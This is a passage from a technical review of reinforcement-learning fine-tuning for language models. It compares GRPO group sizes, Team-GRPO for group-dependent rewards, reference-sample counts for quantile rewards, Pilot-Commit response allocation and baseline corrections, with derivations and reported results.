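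For a symmetric bonus like this one, developers can compensate by multiplying its coefficient by 3 at K = 4 or by 7/3 at K = 8. No multiplier works at K = 2. In general, no multiplier works when the reward is quality multiplied by distance either, because a good response then earns more than a poor one from the same distance. In exact calculations with such rewards, the best coefficient recovered on average 11 per cent of the achievable group reward at K = 2, 89 per cent at K = 4 and 96 per cent at K = 8.

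### Ranks within the group

Some methods replace rewards with ranks or win rates within the group, as Wang, Li and colleagues did for images. Without ties, the win rates in a group always average one half, so the group objective J is constant and its gradient is zero. Training still has an effect, however. Subtracting the group mean subtracts one half from each win rate, so the average update makes responses more likely if they tend to beat others from the current model.

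This is usually what the developer wants from a rank, so the tournament's only harm here is that it favours frequent wins over large ones. If the developer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, however, the win rate's relative weight is K/(K − 1) times what they set, which is double at K = 2 and 14 per cent too high at K = 8. Crediting responses for their effect on groupmates would be a mistake with ranks, because a response's gain is its groupmates' loss and the two would cancel on average.

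### Team-GRPO and its tests

For rewards that do describe the whole group, Gao and colleagues propose *Team-GRPO*. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set of responses S, calculated as if S were the entire group 𝒢. The advantage of response k is

$$A_k=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\})$$

This is K times the change in the group's mean reward that response k causes. The second term doesn't depend on response k, so it reduces noise without biasing the update. With pairwise distances, computing it requires no further model calls. Removing one response from a group of two leaves no pair to measure, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

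The first test used a task simple enough that its outcome could be predicted exactly. Qwen3.5-9B chose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response earned a bonus equal to the share of other responses in its group that gave a different option. Training stops changing the policy when all options still in use have the same effective reward, f + w(1 − π), where f is an option's quality, π is its probability and w is the weight of the bonus in the average update. With the group baseline and K = 4, w is 2/3. The first two options differ in quality by 0.5, so their probabilities must differ by 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75, which gives 87.5 and 12.5 per cent.

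| Method | K | Predicted shares of the four options | Shares after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0% | 100, 0, 0, 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0% | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0% | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0% |
| Baseline from outside the group | 8 | 75.0, 25.0, 0, 0% | 75.1, 24.8, 0, 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7% | 54.1, 28.5, 13.6, 3.8% |

In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the differences between predicted and final probabilities added up to at most 0.018. Tripling the bonus for GRPO at K = 4 brought its result close to that of Team-GRPO, as predicted.

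The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in different countries. The model answered as a random adult from a given country. Its reward was twice the real share of people who gave that answer, minus the share of groupmates who gave it. This reward is highest on average when the model's answers match the country's distribution. On held-out questions, the squared error between the two distributions was 0.20 before training. GRPO with two samples raised it to 0.49, because the penalty for repeating a groupmate's answer cancelled out and the model learned to give the majority answer almost every time. Team-GRPO with two samples lowered the error to 0.08.

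With four and eight samples, GRPO's error was still 0.18, while Team-GRPO's stayed between 0.07 and 0.08. Larger groups didn't close the gap because they reduce only the part of GRPO's error that is finite-sample bias. The rest is a population effect, which remains even in an infinite group. For example, if a population's answers are split 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, GRPO's predicted result is 72.5, 27.5, 0 and 0 per cent at K = 4, and 67.5, 32.5, 0 and 0 at K = 8. In an infinite group it would be 63.3, 33.3, 3.3 and 0, so the model would still never give the least common answer.

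The third test used NoveltyBench, which collects ten responses to each open-ended prompt, counts how many are distinct and scores the usefulness of the whole set. The training reward was quality multiplied by (1 + λD), where D is a response's average distance from its groupmates and λ = 2. At K = 2, the difference between the two rewards depends only on quality, and distance merely amplifies it. Two good responses therefore get zero advantage whether they are different or identical. Gao and colleagues report averages over three runs:

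| | Distinct responses out of 10 | Usefulness of the set | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime below 50, the model trained with GRPO at K = 2 gave 23 in seven of ten responses, while the one trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. Raising λ from 1 to 2 made GRPO's responses less varied at K = 2, because it strengthened the preference for the better response most in pairs whose two responses differed most. Team-GRPO still did better when Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the original, and when a separate language model judged the responses.

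The comparison at K = 8 is less decisive because they trained GRPO there only with λ = 2, and based on their calculations, a better coefficient would probably recover most of the loss. GRPO also gave better first responses at both group sizes, so a developer whose users see only one response has less reason to switch from GRPO.

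## How many samples training needs, and corrections for too few

A model has to generate every extra sample, and a verifier or reward model has to score it. Few experiments have tested the effect of extra samples by varying only their number.

### Reference samples and where the training responses come from

Matrenok and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many reference samples training needs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the chat dataset Magpie-Air, varying the number of reference samples per prompt at several values of β, with three random seeds each. They then measured the average reward of the trained model's responses to test prompts. The same reward model scored both training and test responses, so the study measures how well training optimized that reward, not whether people preferred the result.

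When the reference policy generated the training responses, the test reward rose steadily with the number of reference samples, but when the responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference samples gave nearly the best result.

The steady rise occurs because the empirical quantile becomes less noisy as samples are added. For responses from the reference policy, an empirical quantile computed from n samples has a variance of (n + 2)/(12n). Real variation between responses contributes 1/12 to this variance, and the rest is noise. The noise makes up 2/(n + 2) of the total, which is 67 per cent with one sample, 40 per cent with three and 9 per cent with 20.

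A stronger model's responses mostly lie above the reference samples. A response at the 0.98 quantile has a 98 per cent chance of scoring 1 with one reference sample and a 94 per cent chance with three. Ranking these responses against one another would take hundreds of samples, but training can improve the model without that ranking. Imitation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred Magpie-Air responses raised the length-adjusted test reward from 0.152 to 0.165, while QRPO with one reference sample reached 0.200.

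At β = 0.1, the reference policy's own responses needed relatively few reference samples to give a higher reward than the stronger model's responses. At β = 0.003, they needed many samples to come close to the stronger model's responses, which gave the highest reward in the study.

The threshold in the least-squares update may explain why. At β = 0.1, training should initially raise the probability of the top 23 per cent of reference responses. With three samples, 65 per cent of the reference responses that score 1 belong to that group. At β = 0.003, the threshold is 0.983, so only the top 1.7 per cent should become more likely. Even with 20 samples, only 31 per cent of the responses that score 1 belong to that smaller group, so most of the responses that training makes more likely are the wrong ones.

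The best QRPO models used one reference sample on Magpie-Air, which fits the scaling study, and three on UltraFeedback, a second chat dataset. Using three is harder to justify, because most of the methods compared on UltraFeedback did best with responses from the reference policy, and more samples had helped in that setting. QRPO might have done better on UltraFeedback with 20 samples.

### Scores that need only one reference sample

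Some methods keep the size of the difference between two rewards, which makes a single reference sample more informative. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR). It scores a response with reward r against M reference rewards by

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

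This is an empirical quantile with a smooth curve in place of each win or loss. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO and found in an ablation that one reference reward was enough for good performance.

In the running example, the prompt's rewards have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2.6 and 2.0. With one reference sample, the gap between their empirical quantiles is 1 in 27 per cent of draws and 0 in the rest. The gap between their PAR scores stays between 0.11 and 0.15 whenever the reference reward is within one standard deviation of the mean. PAR's smooth curve is almost straight near zero, so an unusually strong or weak reference shifts both scores by about the same amount and changes the gap little.

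*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the mean of k stored reference rewards instead of using the curve. The shift is the same for every response to a prompt, so even at k = 1 it only adds noise to the policy gradient. At the start of training, the variance of the score is σ²(1 + 1/k), which is twice the minimum of σ² with one reference response and 20 per cent above it with five. In the paper's tests, more reference responses generally helped.

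### Transformed quantiles and the price of 100 samples

A steeply transformed quantile is the opposite case. With one reference sample, the score can only be f(0) or f(1), so its average over draws is

$$f(0)+\left(f(1)-f(0)\right)q$$

This is a straight line in q for every transformation f, so if the model averages over many draws, a single sample cancels the transformation. The exponential reward exp(10q) that Balashankar and colleagues use for best-of-4 needs many samples to keep its shape, but the untransformed quantile in QRPO doesn't.

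Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference samples per prompt and estimate that this took about 29 per cent of total training time. They count each reference sample as one forward pass through the model. Training ran for the equivalent of 80 epochs, each taking as long as three forward passes per prompt because the backward computation takes twice as long as the forward one, so the share is 100/(100 + 240). On this count, 20 samples would take 8 per cent. The estimate assumes that writing a response takes no longer than reading it. If writing instead takes up nearly all the time, and the model writes one response per prompt in each training epoch, the reference samples are 100 of 180 responses, or 56 per cent.

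Sessa and colleagues remark that sampled quantiles were very effective in their experiments "even with a limited number of samples". They used 16 during training and 32 for evaluation, and based the remark on successful runs rather than a comparison of sample sizes. Their J-BOND algorithm gives stronger evidence that small numbers can work. Google used it with two anchor samples per prompt to fine-tune released models including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1, although J-BOND's reward was designed for two samples.

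### Group size with the same prompts

Groups of two can also train a model. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with a policy-gradient method that used groups of two and a leave-one-out baseline. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, groups of two produced about nine tenths of the gain in single-attempt accuracy that groups of 32 did. But in Kim's GSM8K experiments, GRPO with two responses ended more than 5 points below GRPO with eight.

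Such comparisons favour large groups if each step covers the same number of prompts, because larger groups then supply more responses. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports plain GRPO baselines trained with 128 prompts per step. Qwen3-8B's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 47.1 per cent with groups of 16 and 47.3 per cent with groups of 64. Training with the larger groups peaked after about 190 steps instead of 310, but required 1.56 million responses instead of 0.63 million.

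For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, increasing the group size from 16 to 128 responses raised the peak from 41.3 to 44.0 per cent, but took eight times as many responses. Keeping groups of 16 and using the extra responses on more prompts might have helped more.

### Many prompts or many responses

Suppose that a step can use N responses in total, G for each of B prompts. With the leave-one-out update, the expected squared error of the step is

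$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat u-g\|^2=\frac{1}{B}\left(V+\frac{C}{G}+\frac{D}{G(G-1)}\right)=\frac{1}{N}\left(GV+C+\frac{D}{G-1}\right)$$

Here g is the true gradient averaged over all prompts. V measures how much individual prompts' gradients differ from g, C is the noise from a single response when the prompt's mean reward is known, and D is the extra noise from estimating that mean. Larger groups reduce the D term but leave room for fewer prompts, which increases the V term. The C term depends only on the budget.

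For example, let V = 1, C = D = 100 and N = 1,024:

| Group size G | Prompts B | GV | D/(G − 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 2 | 100 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 33 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 14 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 7 | 0.120 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 3 | 0.132 |
| 128 | 8 | 128 | 1 | 0.223 |

The minimum is at

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{D/V}$$

which is 11 in the example. The curve is flat around it, and every group size from 6 to 22 is within 5 per cent of the smallest error.

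This conclusion holds even though small groups are unanimous more often, because a fixed number of responses also makes more of these small groups. If every prompt has a success rate of 1 per cent, 1,024 responses contain about ten passes. Splitting the responses into pairs gives 10.1 mixed groups on average, and splitting them into groups of 16 gives 9.5.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives nearly the same rule. It bounds the trained policy's shortfall in reward by an expression containing

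$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

and obtains G* = √(c₃/c₁). The constants depend on the prompts and the model. The budget N and the number of training steps cancel, so the best group size should stay the same when a developer trains for longer or with more responses per step. The paper calls this property universality. The rule minimizes an upper bound on the shortfall, and the group size that minimizes a bound need not minimize the shortfall itself.

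### Tests of the optimal group size

The paper first tested the rule on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct and 1,024 responses per step. It compared six group sizes from 4 to 128, with five runs of each. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at four of five checkpoints, from step 300 to step 800, and groups of 16 were very close at two of them. Most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

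The second test used the harder MATH dataset and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a single run for each combination of group size and budget. The table gives final accuracy in per cent:

| Responses per step | G = 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

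Groups of 64 did best at the two smaller budgets and groups of 128 at the largest. The paper suggests that this shift occurs because the dataset has a finite number of prompts, which the theory does not account for. Chance is a simpler explanation. In the first row, accuracy falls by 1.9 points from G = 4 to G = 8 and then rises by 2.6 at G = 16, which a smooth trade-off would not produce.

Quadrupling the budget didn't raise accuracy either. The row averages are 76.9, 77.3 and 77.1, so sampling noise probably wasn't what limited training on MATH at these budgets. When four times as many responses make no difference, how they are divided can't matter much. The tests also found the best size by trying all six, without measuring c₁ and c₃, so they check whether the best size is constant but not whether the formula predicts it.

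The rule applies to updates that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. When an update does, changing the group size G also changes how much weight hard prompts receive, so tuning G partly changes the training objective.

### Giving some prompts more responses

Prompts needn't all get the same number of responses. If prompt x gets G_x responses and each of them contributes noise C_x, the prompts' noise adds up to the sum of C_x/G_x. For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when

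$$G_x\propto\sqrt{C_x}$$

With pass-or-fail rewards, C_x is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) if v has the same average length for every prompt. A prompt with a 50 per cent success rate should then get 2.3 times as many responses as one at 5 per cent and five times as many as one at 1 per cent. Because the factor (G − 1)/G now varies with each prompt's group size, the leave-one-out baseline is needed to keep the prompts' weights equal.

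This allocation minimizes noise in the gradient of the average success rate. A developer who wants the weighting that infinitely large standardized groups would produce would do the opposite and give hard prompts the largest groups, because those prompts need the most samples to reach that weighting.

Success rates are unknown in advance, so Kim and colleagues estimate them during training. Their method, Pilot-Commit, starts with three times as many prompts as it will train on and draws a few *pilot* responses to each. It keeps prompts on which 12.5 to 75 per cent of these responses pass, and draws the remaining *commit* responses only for those. With 64 responses per trained prompt, a step draws 16 pilot responses for each of 384 prompts, then 48 more for each of the 128 it keeps. The total is 12,288 responses, compared with 8,192 for GRPO.

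Each step costs more, but the model needs fewer steps. The table gives the millions of responses needed to reach a common target accuracy, with the large groups containing 128 responses for the smallest model and 64 for the others:

| Model | Large groups, Pilot-Commit | Large groups, GRPO | Groups of 16, Pilot-Commit | Groups of 16, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.57 | 15.97 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
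| 4B | 1.66 | 2.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 8B | 1.04 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 14B | 2.15 | 4.10 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

With large groups, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit. With groups of 16, the saving was smaller, and it almost vanished for two of the four models, because the pilot uses eight of the 16 responses and skipping a prompt saves only the other eight. A version of *DAPO* that always drew full groups for three times as many prompts reached the target in six comparisons, and in those it needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit.

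Pilot-Commit also saved computing time. On 64 GPUs, a step with the 14-billion-parameter model took 299 seconds with Pilot-Commit and 248 with GRPO. Based on the step counts implied by the table, Pilot-Commit reached the target in roughly 15 hours and GRPO in roughly 34.

Pilot-Commit's filter changes how much each prompt counts in training, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as preserving the training objective. With 16 pilot responses, the chance of keeping a prompt is 99 per cent if its success rate is 50 per cent, 49 per cent if the rate is 10 per cent, and only 7 per cent if the rate is 90 per cent. Unanimous groups produce no update, but Pilot-Commit also discards mixed groups that would have produced one, so it shifts weight away from easy prompts. Returning to skipped prompts in later epochs doesn't restore their weight, because the same filter applies again.

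Some of the gain could come from this reweighting rather than from less noise. Removing the upper limit of 75 per cent left final accuracy about the same, which suggests that the shift away from easy prompts contributed little to the gain. Removing the lower limit reduced accuracy slightly.

Pilot-Commit also permanently removes a prompt once all its pilot responses pass. In one comparison this cut the average number of responses per step from 33,379 to 25,676, and peak accuracy barely changed (46.8 per cent with removal and 46.9 without). The rule is still subject to sampling error, since a prompt with a success rate of 90 per cent passes all 16 pilot attempts 19 per cent of the time.

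### Replacing the group's standard deviation

When more responses are too expensive, developers can use the existing ones differently. The corrections below differ in whether they address noise or bias:

| Correction | What it removes | What remains or is new | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale instead of s | Noise and bias from s, reweighting of prompts | Noise in the group mean | One more setting to tune |
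| Standard deviation of the whole batch | Nearly the same | Noise in the group mean | Almost none |
| Mean reward from past visits | Noise in the group mean | Lag behind the current model | Storage and repeated visits |
| Shrinkage toward a pooled mean | Part of the noise in the group mean | The rest of that noise | Almost none |
| Learned quantile function | Most sampling noise in the quantile | Errors of the learned function | Training a second model |

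For ordinary rewards, subtracting the group mean causes no bias beyond a constant factor, so the remaining finite-sample bias comes from the divisor. Replacing the divisor with a fixed scale, such as the multiplier of 6 that Weng and colleagues used, removes that bias completely. It also removes the effects that the division would have even in arbitrarily large groups, which is why dropping the division largely corrected the overconfident forecasts that Bereket and Leskovec studied.

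The whole batch's standard deviation is almost a fixed scale, though it adjusts during training. In a batch of 128 groups of eight, it is calculated from 1,024 rewards, so its sampling error is about 2 per cent if the rewards are normally distributed, and no single response can change it much. For the smaller model in the tests by Ge and colleagues, dividing by it worked better than not dividing at all but worse than dividing by the group's standard deviation, presumably because the extra weight the group's standard deviation gives to hard and easy prompts was useful.

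A compromise is to shrink the group's variance toward the batch's. In a group of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01, standard GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the divisor is the square root of the average of the group and batch variances, the advantage is 0.009. This prevents near-ties from producing large updates. It reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the divisor still depends on the response being scored.

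### Borrowing information about the mean

Better estimates of the mean reduce noise only. (The median baseline gives up the exact average update in return for fewer sign flips, and Team-GRPO corrects a bias that arises only when rewards depend on the rest of the group.)

Rewards from earlier visits to the same prompt can help estimate its baseline. If the model hadn't changed, averaging the rewards from m earlier visits with G responses each would give a baseline that is independent of the current responses and has variance σ²/(mG). But the model changes during training, so the old average can be wrong. If the success rate on a prompt has risen from 30 to 50 per cent since the last visit, the old baseline is too low by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to a reward variance of 0.25. That is 16 per cent more noise, slightly worse than the 14 per cent added by a leave-one-out mean of the current rewards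 in a group of eight.

A prompt may also have few past visits to average. In Kim and colleagues' 1,000-step GRPO run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training went through the 85,000 prompts about one and a half times, so most prompts had at most one earlier visit. Past averages are better suited to long training on few prompts, such as the 80 epochs used by Balashankar and colleagues. HA-DW also keeps a running success rate, but it does so for the model as a whole and uses the rate to reweight advantages instead of as a baseline.

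Other prompts in the same batch are a fresher source. Let b_i be the leave-one-out mean and m the average reward on the other prompts. A shrunken baseline combines them:

$$w\,b_i+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/(G-1)}$$

Here τ² is the variance of mean reward across prompts, and σ² is the average variance of rewards within a prompt. This w minimizes the average squared error of the baseline. Neither part of the baseline depends on response i, so the update remains unbiased.

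If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. The table shows how much noise the baseline adds to that of a perfectly known mean, assuming that v is much longer for single responses than on average:

| Group size G | Weight w on the group | Extra noise, leave-one-out | Extra noise, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 14% | 11% |
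| 16 | 0.88 | 7% | 6% |

With groups of two, total variance falls by a third, the same reduction as drawing 50 per cent more responses would give. With groups of eight, it falls by less than 3 per cent, so a training experiment would be most likely to show a benefit with groups of two to four.

Part of the gain comes from unanimous groups. If all eight responses in a group fail and the pooled mean is 0.5, each gets an advantage of −0.11 instead of zero. The group's standard deviation is zero in this case, so shrinkage requires dividing by a fixed or pooled scale instead.

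### Estimating quantiles with a model

Shrinkage does little for empirical quantiles if it uses only the n samples. A natural version replaces k/n with (k + 1)/(n + 2), the average true quantile of reference responses with that score. But

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}=\frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{n+2}$$

so every score shrinks toward 1/2 by the same factor. In a policy gradient with a baseline, this is equivalent to raising β by a factor of (n + 2)/n. The shrunken score is never zero, which keeps its logarithm finite, but it contains no new information.

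The learned quantile function of Sessa and colleagues does bring in new information, because it learns from other prompts. They start from a copy of the reference policy and train it to output a probability q_θ(x, y) by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\}\log q_\theta+\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y')>R(x,y)\}\log(1-q_\theta)\right]$$

The true quantile minimizes this loss, even though each comparison has only two outcomes, win or lose. One reference sample per prompt is therefore enough, and the function can generalize from one prompt to similar ones. In the summarization experiment, the function worked about as well as using 16 sampled responses.

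The method replaces sampling noise with the function's errors. Sampling noise averages out over new samples for the same prompt, but a function that consistently overrates long summaries will keep doing so until further training corrects it. The function can also score a worse response above a better one on the same prompt, which empirical quantiles never do. Sessa and colleagues call their version naive and suggest enforcing the correct order. The second language model also needs memory and computing time, which offset part of the saving of 15 samples per prompt.

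They also suggest assuming a shape for the reward distribution, such as a normal curve, estimating its mean and standard deviation from the n samples, and reading the quantile off the curve. If the rewards really are normal, the standard error at q = 0.99 is about half that of the empirical quantile in large samples, a reduction that would otherwise take nearly four times as many samples. The estimate also doesn't saturate, since a response that beats every sample by a wide margin scores higher than one that barely beats them. But if the real tail is heavier or lighter than the normal curve's, the quantile has a bias that more samples don't remove. Relative to the quantity being estimated, this bias is largest near the top of the scale, the range that most affects training when β is small.
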